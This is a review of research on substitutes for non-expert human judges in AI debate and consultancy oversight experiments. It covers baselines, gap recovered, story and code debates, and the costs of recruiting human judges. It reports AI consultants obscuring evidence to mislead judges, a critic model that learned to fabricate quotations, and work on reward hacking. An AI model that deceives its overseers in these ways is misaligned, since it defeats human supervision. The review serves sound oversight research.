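# Substitutes for non-expert human judges in debate and oversight experiments

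## What does an oversight experiment need from its judge?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better than its supervisors at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to give models reliable supervision, "in the form of labels, reward signals, or critiques", by methods that still work after the models reach human level. Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes the model produce more outputs like the highly rated ones. RLHF therefore depends on raters being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of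 complicated code. A human rater cannot realistically check whether that code is safe, so a high rating may only reward it for looking safe.

Most proposals for scalable oversight use AI systems to help the supervisor. Testing such a proposal requires a judge, the person or model that reads the experts' arguments and decides which answer is right. The judge should be a non-expert who cannot reliably answer the question without help, since otherwise a correct verdict would not be evidence that the help worked. Suitable people are slow and costly to recruit, so most experimenters use a language model instead (a model judge). Whether that substitution is sound depends on what the judge has to do, which is easiest to see in debate and consultancy, the two protocols these experiments mostly compare.

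### Debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge, who likes warm weather, leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

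The judge in this exchange doesn't have to consider everything relevant to a vacation. Irving and colleagues picture the possible arguments as a tree, with replies branching off each point, and a debate as a single path down it. If both agents are strong, the path they take is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a game of Go between strong players is evidence about the opening move, and a novice can tell who won by counting the score.

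A mathematical example from the same paper shows how little the judge may need. Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. Alice states a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for one of the two halves must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob again picks the false part, and they continue until the dispute concerns one number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number to settle a count that the judge could never carry out.

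All this rests on Irving and colleagues' explicit claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on the judge, because a refutation wins only if the judge can recognise it as one.

Consultancy came later, as a comparison for debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers while the judge asks it questions. The experimenters assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half of the time. In the vacation example, if Bali is the right answer and the consultant is assigned Alaska, it might tell the judge, truthfully, that an ordinary passport application will take too long for Bali. If the judge asks whether there is a way round this, the consultant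 can change the subject to how pleasant Alaska is in summer. In the debate, Bob had every reason to mention expedited service, but here nobody does. Michael and colleagues examined the mistakes of judges who had questioned human consultants and traced 52% of them to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with one unreliable expert and a rater who cannot check it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the term to any person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which includes ordinary chatbot use. But a deployed model is presumably not wrong half the time, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also ran an "open" form, in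 which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself have given. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but the model judges were about as easily convinced when it had chosen wrongly. So consultancy's weakness does not come only from forcing the consultant to lie.

### A judge between ignorance and incompetence

To score a judge, the experimenter must know the true answer, which seems to rule out the questions that scalable oversight is for. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested a way round this, known as sandwiching. The experimenter chooses a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group, with the model's help, then tries to reproduce the judgements of the more capable group. For example, people who cannot code might try to get good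 short programs out of a coding model, or people who speak only English might supervise a model that translates into French. The experts take no part until the end, when they mark the results.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with test questions that have a fixed answer key, and most later debate experiments have done the same. The experimenter holds the key, the AI debaters have the relevant information or skill, and the judge is supposed to have neither.

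An oversight experiment needs a judge who doesn't already know the answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, observe that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can work out the answer and ignore the transcript. High accuracy would then not show that debate helped. The same problem can arise with human judges. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant in each group of five from their results for doing too well without help.

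A judge who cannot follow an argument also spoils the experiment. Kenton and colleagues had a strong model, Gemini Pro 1.5, debate before judges of different ability. On questions with no hidden source text, the weakest judge, Gemma7B, and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, both did worse after reading a debate than when they simply answered. They interpret this as Gemma7B being too weak to reveal much about the protocols, and Gemini Pro 1.5 being too close in ability to the debaters for debate to help. They put most weight on the two judges in between, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, for which debate brought a small benefit or none. A finding that debate did not help can therefore mean that debate does not work, that the judge did not need it, or that the judge was too weak to use it, and the accuracy figure is much the same in each case.

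More recently, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a form of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticises it. Debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. Some judges only summarised what the critic said. Three of the five model pairings met this condition, and all three showed statistically significant gains.

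An oversight experiment needs a judge who doesn't know the subject but can check arguments about it. People often meet both requirements. A history professor who hasn't read a short story, for example, doesn't know its plot but can still weigh two accounts of it. Language models tend not to combine the two, because a model that reasons better has usually also learned more facts. Khan and colleagues tried a less capable judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 debaters and found no improvement, which they suspected was due to the judge's poor deliberation. For their main experiment, they instead gave the debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not read, which let them use their most capable model, GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge.

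### Two baselines and the gap between them

Whether a judge really sits between ignorance and incompetence is something an experimenter can measure. The unaided baseline is the judge's accuracy with no help from the experts, given only the question and the possible answers. The informed baseline is the judge's accuracy when it has the information that the experts have, for instance the full story. Khan and colleagues call these the naive and expert judges; Kenton and colleagues call them question answering without and with the article. Gap recovered is the share of the distance between a lower and an upper baseline that a protocol closes:

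gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − lower baseline) / (upper baseline − lower baseline)

The lower baseline here is unaided, and the upper baseline is informed. Three hypothetical judges each answer 100 two-option questions.

| Invented judge | Unaided | Informed | After debate | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant but competent | 50% | 90% | 78% | 0.70 |
| Already knows the answers | 88% | 90% | 89% | 0.50 |
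| Cannot follow the material | 50% | 54% | 52% | 0.50 |

Debate closed 28 points of the first judge's 40-point gap between scores with and without the story, and a gap that wide makes the resulting figure of 0.70 meaningful. The judge who already knows the material has a gap of only two questions, so one lucky guess shifts the result by 0.50. The judge who cannot follow the material also has a narrow gap, because it does hardly better than chance even with the story. Checking for a wide gap is therefore a first test of any judge, human or model, and experimenters can do it before staging any debates.

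Burns and colleagues introduced gap recovered, which they called "performance gap recovered", for a different experiment, in which they trained a strong model on a weak model's answers. A score of 0 meant the strong model was only as accurate as the weak one, and a score of 1 meant it was as accurate as when trained on correct answers. Khan and colleagues applied the formula to judges and reported that debate recovered about 60% of the gap on their hidden-story questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports 45% at peak accuracy in a training run on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The two studies used different tasks and baselines, so these figures don't show that debate worked better in the earlier one.

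Many tasks have no hidden document to give the judge, and so no informed baseline of this kind. The unaided baseline then matters more. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but on questions without a hidden text it had little or no advantage over the judge's own unaided answers.

The unaided baseline can also come from the same judge in the same session. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after a debate. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. Results for model judges were mixed. When the experimenters did nothing to induce a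 false belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models were right about 85% of the time before the debate, which suggests they were hardly non-experts. Their high initial accuracy may explain some of the contrast in the paper's title, though the model judges did not show comparable gains in most of the other settings either.

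### Candidates for the job, and what it means for them to agree

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they expected human time to run short, so they also proposed training a model to predict the human verdict and judge most debates. They argued that this model could be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, and that researchers could test it by showing the same debates to the model and to people. Kenton and colleagues used off-the-shelf models as "stand-ins for human judges" to save money and work faster, and their study took about five million model calls. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

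An oversight experiment can use four main kinds of judge. Human non-experts lack the relevant knowledge because the topic is outside their field or because the experimenter keeps the source text from them. Weaker models are less capable than the debaters, and the experimenter relies on that difference to make them non-experts. A strong model can judge under feigned ignorance, following an instruction to judge as if it lacked knowledge that it has. A knowledge-limited judge is a model whose weights lack the knowledge because its developers removed it by further training (unlearning), excluded it from the training data, or ended the training data at an early date.

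How good a substitute has to be depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. Level agreement means that human and model judges are equally accurate. Ranking agreement means that both are more accurate under the same protocol. Trend agreement means that, as debaters get stronger, the accuracy of both kinds of judge changes in the same direction. Suppose that people are right in 85% of debates and 72% of consultancies, while a model judge is right in 70% of debates and 60% of consultancies. The levels are far apart, but the ranking agrees because both do better with debate. If stronger debaters raise human accuracy in debate to 89% and the model's to 73%, the trend under debate agrees as well.

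A model judge is useful even if it only ranks protocols the way human judges would. A researcher with twenty variants of a debate protocol cannot test them all on people, but can test all twenty with a model judge and take the best two to human participants. The model judge can be right less often than a person would be, as long as it favors the same variants. A safety claim, such as that a person assisted by debate will catch nine wrong answers in ten, requires knowing the level of human accuracy. The long-term hope for debate, that supervision will keep up as AI systems improve, is a claim about the trend in that accuracy.

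Ranking agreement is the least demanding requirement for choosing between protocols, but a substitute judge may not meet it. Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may make different kinds of errors than people will make when supervising much stronger systems. The ranking can also change from one model judge to another. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two experts work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. With one pair of experts and three judges of increasing strength, the collaborative protocol was 6.3% ahead of debate for the weakest judge and 3.7% and 2.8% behind it for the two stronger judges. These differences are modest, but a researcher who had tested only the weakest judge would have chosen the protocol that worked less well for the other two.

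## What have human non-experts shown as judges, and why are they hard to use?

A model judge is supposed to stand in for a person, so it matters how well people judge. In two early experiments, debate did not help human judges. In a later experiment, debate beat consultancy, but only when the debaters were human. Another project, with judges who could not program, did not get beyond pilot studies.

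### Debates about stories

The first three experiments drew their questions from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three short quotations from the story. The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story. Some tasks showed only the story, some added the quotations, and some added both the quotations and the arguments.

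The quotations helped judges, but adding arguments did not. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that passed both of the researchers' plausibility tests. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The opposing writers worked independently, so neither exposed the other's false claims. Of 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

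For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to rebut the original arguments. The 16 judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. Judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly after reading the arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% with only the story and quotations. When the researchers changed the bonuses to encourage abstaining, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

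In both experiments the judge could open the story. Michael and colleagues suspect that a judge who can skim the text learns so much from it that the arguments hardly matter. Their own judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, which averaged 3.5% of the text in debates between people. In 91% of debates, these judges began with little idea which answer was right, giving each a probability between 45% and 55%. They could also question the debaters and keep the debate going until they were satisfied, with a small penalty to their score.

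| Experts | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

With human experts, debate's ten-point lead over consultancy was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, the two protocols did not differ significantly, in large part because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). GPT-4 was also a poor debater. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. The ranking of the two protocols therefore depended on who was arguing, even though all the judges were human.

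The 84% figure comes from 19 participants, all of whom both debated and judged. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six were members of the research team, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary members of the public. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them. The contrast with the two earlier experiments does not isolate the effect of hiding the story, because Michael and colleagues also let debates run longer and let judges ask questions.

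Their judges had no prior opinion about the stories, whereas *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports on judges recruited for either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy in both groups, although the benefits were larger for judges with mainstream views.

People recruited as non-experts may also know more than the experimenter intends. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had answered questions better with a chatbot's help than they or the chatbot could alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy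 would beat both the person alone and the model alone without anyone evaluating an argument, and it would stop working once the model knew everything the person did.

They then ran their own experiment with 192 participants and questions chosen to be hard without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

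### The NYU code-debate pilots

Hiding a story from judges leaves them ignorant of one document, but a future AI system might understand whole subjects that its supervisors do not. Researchers at New York University tried to create this wider gap in knowledge by asking people who could not program to judge debates about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes the two pilots they ran before giving up.

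The judge saw a Python function, an input to it, and two possible outputs, one correct and one false output generated by GPT-4. The judge could question the debaters or the consultant and search the web. The same five people took part in both pilots, and all had previously worked on the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues. In each pilot, each person judged two debates and two consultancies, for a total of ten of each.

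The first pilot used fairly simple functions, with GPT-4 Turbo as debater and consultant. Judges were right in eight of the ten debates and all ten consultancies. One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I". For the text "Hello world" the answer is plainly 0, but a consultant had to defend 1. When pressed for evidence, it appealed to the function's "abstract evaluative condition" and to a metaphorical reading of how sentences begin. The judge concluded that the consultant had no evidence. In another session, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. One judge reported working out a function's answer alone, step by step, so that judge may not have been a non-expert on that question.

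For the second pilot, the researchers chose much harder functions and switched to Claude 3 Opus. Claude refused to take part if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so they removed every hint. They also gave the models a step-by-step record of the program running. The model arguing for the wrong output got a record that another copy of Claude had altered to fit that output. The records helped a little, but the models still made obvious mistakes, such as one consultant's claim that 14 is less than 5. Judges were right in eight of ten debates and nine of ten consultancies. As with GPT-4 in the story experiment, they did better when the consultant was wrong, giving the correct answer an average probability of 87.5%, compared with about 66% when the consultant was right.

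Making the questions easier or harder did not solve the problem. On easy questions, Claude usually knew the right answer and often refused or changed sides when assigned the wrong one. On hard questions, it was more willing to argue for the wrong answer, but the model defending the right answer also made more mistakes. This was the main reason the researchers dropped the project.

The scores are weak evidence about whether debate is worse than consultancy. Both errors in the first pilot's debates were on the same question, and two errors placed at random among the 20 sessions would both land in debates about a quarter of the time. The high accuracy in consultancy is more informative, because it means dishonest consultants almost never fooled the judge. The postmortem concludes that the setting was not valid and that the result does not count against debate. For an experiment with human judges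 to be valid, the experts must also be capable of misleading them.

The judges also had trouble with web searches. They averaged between 0.8 and 2.3 per session, and the searches were often useless because the judges knew too little to tell what was worth looking up. Several times a judge searched for the name of a variable, an arbitrary label that means nothing outside the program. Judges need useful searches because a skilled liar could invent false but consistent rules for Python, and exposing them would take an outside source.

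The researchers considered using a model as the judge, which would have let them adjust the debaters' instructions much faster. But a model able to judge well would probably also know the answers. It would therefore have to imitate an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming, which the author calls "a pretty specific target".

### What makes human judges costly

Experimenters have to find suitable people, test them, pay them and keep their attention. For the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues received 144 applications, hired 32 judges and kept 16 of them after a pilot. For the one-turn experiment, 400 people took a short reading test, 249 scored above the 90% threshold, and 194 went on to judge.

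Screening judges is difficult because the obvious criterion, how often they answer correctly, favors people who already know the subject or read exceptionally well. The resulting group is more accurate than ordinary non-experts. The 16 judges in the two-turn experiment were the more accurate half of the pilot group. The comparison between conditions is still fair because the same people judged with and without arguments, but their accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate an average reader would be.

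It is safer to screen for attention with material made for that purpose. About one in ten tasks in the one-turn experiment was a catch trial, which looked like any other task but had an easy answer. For example, Parrish and colleagues would attach an argument about a different question to the wrong answer, so anyone reading carefully would reject it. Workers who got fewer than 60% of these right could not continue, and 6.2% lost access this way. Catch trials measure whether workers are paying attention, without measuring how well they judge real arguments.

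Human judges also learn during an experiment. Accuracy in the one-turn experiment rose by about four percentage points with practice, and most of the gain came after a worker's first 20 tasks. Michael and colleagues encouraged learning by telling judges the right answer after every session, because they wanted to know how well debate works when everyone involved is good at it. Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after the initial training, to minimize learning. But judges can still learn about the subject without feedback. Someone who judges fifty debates about Python will pick up some Python from the debaters, including those who are lying.

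A judge stops being ignorant of a story even faster, after reading quotations from it to decide a single question. Michael and colleagues therefore allowed each person to judge only one question per story. Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single debate, so their 507 human decisions required 507 people. A model judge has no access to earlier sessions unless the experimenter provides them, so it can judge any number of questions about the same story, starting fresh each time.

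Even motivated judges lose concentration. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Incentives don't always work as intended. Some judges in the two-turn experiment avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive, so the researchers had to change the bonuses and reassure them that they would not lose the job for abstaining.

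Using human judges takes time. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to final results. They spent part of that time finding and organising human debaters. An experiment with AI debaters avoids that step, but the judges still have to read every transcript.

### Participants who may ask an AI

Chatbots have added another difficulty, because a participant who consults one is no longer an unaided human judge. A chatbot may be able to give the answer from its training data, even when the experimenter has hidden the source. Michael and colleagues used public-domain stories and thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on them.

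Estimates of how often participants use language models to answer vary widely. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports that 34% of surveyed participants from one online platform said they had used them to help answer open-ended questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) checked responses to a survey they ran in summer 2025 for signs such as pasted text, and flagged fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. The one-turn debate experiment used Mechanical Turk, but it appeared in April 2022, before ChatGPT. If it were repeated there now, some of the judgments could come from chatbots instead of people.

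The best evidence of how often online participants use AI comes from observing them directly. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with their 712,930 submissions on Prolific. Of these people, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they used it in only 1% of submissions. The data did not cover other chatbots, which most of them also used, so the true rate may be higher. But the sample included only regular ChatGPT users, who probably rely on AI more than the average participant.

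A 1% rate of AI use would hardly affect a large debate experiment. If a chatbot that was always right supplied one verdict in a hundred, accuracy would rise from 50% to 50.5%. But debate experiments are more exposed to AI use than most experiments. Sehgal and colleagues found that it was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and that about half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge, reading or reasoning. They also found that 5% of workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. In an experiment with 20 judges, one such worker could supply a twentieth of the verdicts.

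AI use by judges is hard to detect because a verdict is often just a click. Prolific's detector checks only free-text answers, while about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or short exact answers. The risk of losing payment is also little deterrent. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions explicitly banned AI, and the workers were paid for all 60. Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked to avoid it, but use there was already so low that the request may have made little difference. They recommend recording keystrokes. Experimenters can also have judges work in a supervised room, but this makes recruitment slower and more expensive.

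### Human judges and automated research

The slowness of human judges matters more once AI agents can run the rest of an experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents look for training methods that would reduce a particular fault, such as deception, in a small language model. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour and use the resulting automatic score to help choose what to try next. The agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and the best method came from roughly 150 scored. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers who contributed ideas for comparison received $150 an hour.

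Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure, which they contrast with problems such as scalable oversight, where success is harder to check. If agents searched for better debate protocols in the same way, with people as judges, they would need many human judgements. Testing 150 protocols with just 50 judgements each would take 7,500, about 18 times as many as Michael and colleagues collected between February and August 2023. Large-scale online recruitment might cut the work to weeks, but the agents would still spend most of their time waiting. With a model judge, they could finish overnight, and if a mistake were found in the morning, they could rerun everything the next night.

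A model judge's speed is less useful if the model is a poor substitute for a human judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automating alignment research could produce convincing but wrong safety evidence, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Researchers cannot safely observe whether a powerful AI would cause serious harm in the real world, so they measure something else and judge what it implies. If that judgement is mistaken, agents may produce much research that repeats the mistake. Copies of the same model are also likely to make similar errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

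Their argument covers alignment research in general, but it applies directly to model judges. If a judge slightly preferred longer speeches, agents that tested 150 protocols against it would tend to select those that encourage long speeches. Repeating the search would confirm the choice, because extra runs reduce random error but not the judge's bias. Chen and colleagues note that even without such a bias, the best of 150 noisy scores will be too high, because chance has probably raised it. They tested the agents' methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and found that improvements from optimising for only one benchmark did not carry over.

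In debate research, human judges can provide that independent test. The objection from Bowkis and colleagues is much stronger when a model judge makes the final decision than when it only helps to narrow the search. If a protocol scores well with the model but fails with people, the error wastes one human study, provided that someone runs it. The opposite error is easier to miss, because a protocol that people would have used well may never be tested with them if the model ranks it low. Researchers can look for that error by testing a few of the rejected protocols with people.

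## In what ways can a judge be weaker than the experts?

Suppose a library uses a program to work out fines for overdue books. The program takes the number of days from a date routine in another file and multiplies it by a daily rate. The routine counts both the due date and the date of return, so someone who is one day late pays for two. Alice tells the judge that the program has a bug, and Bob says it doesn't.

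A judge can have a knowledge gap, a reasoning gap or a time gap. A judge with a knowledge gap may reason well but have only the main program, not the file with the date routine, so she has no grounds for doubting Bob when he says the routine counts correctly. A judge with a reasoning gap has both files but cannot follow them. Alice explains the double counting, Bob answers that the daily rate makes up for it, and the judge believes Bob, although the code shows that it does not. A judge with a time gap could find the fault in an afternoon, but he has five minutes to check a program of 300 files and spends that time on the wrong files.

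The judge without the file needs one fact from Alice, the judge who can't follow the code needs smaller steps, and the judge in a hurry needs to know where to look. Future supervisors may need all three kinds of help, because an AI system may have read research that they haven't, reason in ways they can't follow, or write code faster than they can read it. But a debate that provides one kind may not provide the others, so an experiment's result can depend on which weakness the experimenter chose.

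### Hiding the text

Many debate experiments create a knowledge gap by hiding a document from the judge. An experimenter can also ask about an obscure subject, but this works better on people than on models. In a study by Carro and colleagues, human judges averaged 48.5% before any debate, no better than guessing, while model judges without an induced false belief averaged 79.6%. Hiding a document works on both, as long as the judge couldn't have learned the answer elsewhere. Science-fiction stories usually meet that condition. Kenton and colleagues hid Wikipedia articles from judges in one task, but remark that the models probably knew many of the facts anyway.

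A judge who can't see the document needs some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues point out that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. In their experiment, the debaters had more information than the judge, as a stand-in for better reasoning. The debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but not alter them. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won for 88.9% of the pictures, even though the liar could pick the most promising wrong digit.

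In experiments with text, quotations serve the same purpose as pixels in experiments with images. In the story debates of Michael and colleagues, a debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and the judge saw the quotations highlighted as genuine. Kenton and colleagues had debaters mark the passages they were quoting. A program then searched the article for exactly those words and labelled each passage as verified or unverified. With such a tool, Alice could quote the line of the date routine that counts both days, and the judge would know that the line exists, but not whether Alice has explained it correctly or whether the next line reverses its effect.

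The judge's ignorance is unusually easy to control in this design, because the experimenter knows what information is missing and can supply it to measure the informed baseline. The experimenter can also use a judge of any ability. But each round of debate reveals more of the text, and Michael and colleagues note that debaters with unlimited rounds could reveal the whole story. They therefore scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. For a judge who was 80% sure of the right answer, another round lowered the score about as much as a drop to 77% would.

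The drawback is that the experiment may measure how well debate retrieves evidence rather than how well the judge evaluates arguments. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the unaided judge sees less information than the judge of a debate. Debate can therefore beat the unaided baseline just by showing the judge the right passage. In the library dispute, Alice's quotation might settle the matter before the judge had considered anything Bob said.

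There is some evidence that part of debate's gain comes from retrieval. Kenton and colleagues point to a result from Khan and colleagues, whose judges did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds didn't help those judges either, although debate is supposed to work through rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the passage, and also takes this as a sign of retrieval.

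Retrieval is still useful to a supervisor with a million documents to consider, and a dishonest debater can quote selectively. Michael and colleagues also tried to choose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that one quotation wouldn't settle them. The harder problem is that much of what a future AI system knows may not be in any document that a program can search. A model might infer from thousands of scattered texts that a compound is dangerous, leaving no single line to verify. Kenton and colleagues doubt that human supervisors of such systems could rely on a quotation tool.

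### Showing the judge everything

To test reasoning separately, the experimenter has to show the judge all the relevant facts. PrOntoQA, one of the tasks Kenton and colleagues used, does this with artificial logic problems that require no outside knowledge. Each problem states its premises, such as that Fae is a cat, and the judge has to work out what follows from them. The researchers made the wrong answer by reversing statements in the correct chain of reasoning, so that "is" became "is not".

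Experiments with model judges usually create a reasoning gap by choosing a judge less capable than the debaters. A reasoning gap is harder to create on its own with human judges, because someone who can't follow a program usually doesn't know the rules of the programming language either. The judges in the NYU code pilots therefore had both a reasoning gap and a knowledge gap.

A judge that reasons less well than the debaters can choose the wrong side even when it has all the evidence and hears the correct argument. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, got wrong. Twelve were about logic problems, and in eleven of these the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't act on it. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular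 falsehoods. Only one of those errors was a failure of logic, while six came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its answer.

Debate is supposed to deal with this by making the disputed step smaller, as in the prime-counting example. Irving and colleagues imagine reducing even a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, to a single inference the judge can check. Present experiments imitate this poorly, because the debaters are only somewhat better than the judge at the task, and a weaker model is also worse at weighing arguments, the one skill the judge is supposed to keep.

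### Five minutes for a half-hour story

Bowman and colleagues compared participants who lacked knowledge with participants who lacked time. Both groups answered four-option questions, alone or with a 52-billion-parameter chatbot. One group took exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from high-school to professional level. Many of these questions require specialist knowledge. The other group answered QuALITY questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The stories normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

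| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The chatbot's help closed 55% of the gap to estimated expert performance on exam questions and 63% on stories. The comparison is rough because the expert figure for the exams is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

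People used the chatbot differently on the two tasks. Those answering exam questions mostly had to look for inconsistencies. They asked it for facts and definitions, asked it whether each option was true or false, one at a time, and restarted the conversation about twice per question to see whether it would contradict itself. Those with a story had no time to read the whole text, but they could check any one claim about it. They asked the chatbot for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

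Calibration error is the average gap between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. With the chatbot's help, participants' calibration error rose from 6 to 12 points on exam questions and fell from 17 to 7 on stories. We would expect this if people can tell good help from bad only when they can check it, though each group had just four people after exclusions.

The two people excluded for doing too well also illustrate the difference. Without help, one scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues thought the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading. A five-minute limit creates little time gap for a fast enough reader.

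A time limit simulates a supervisor who has far too much to review. It doesn't simulate one who could never understand something the AI does, since anyone in the story group could have answered properly with another half hour. The experiment was also easier than real oversight because participants learned the right answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of using the chatbot worked.

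### Limiting a model's time

A language model can take in a whole story in seconds, so a five-minute limit barely restricts it. The nearest equivalent is a limit on how much reasoning it may write before it answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* turned off the judge's written reasoning and held its reply to under fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the mathematics problems by itself. One model proposed a solution and another criticised it. Letting the proposer answer the criticism helped this restricted judge but not the ordinary one. Even with the problem and the solution in front of it, the restricted judge was also easily swayed by a critic that had learned to make up quotations, as a hurried person might be.

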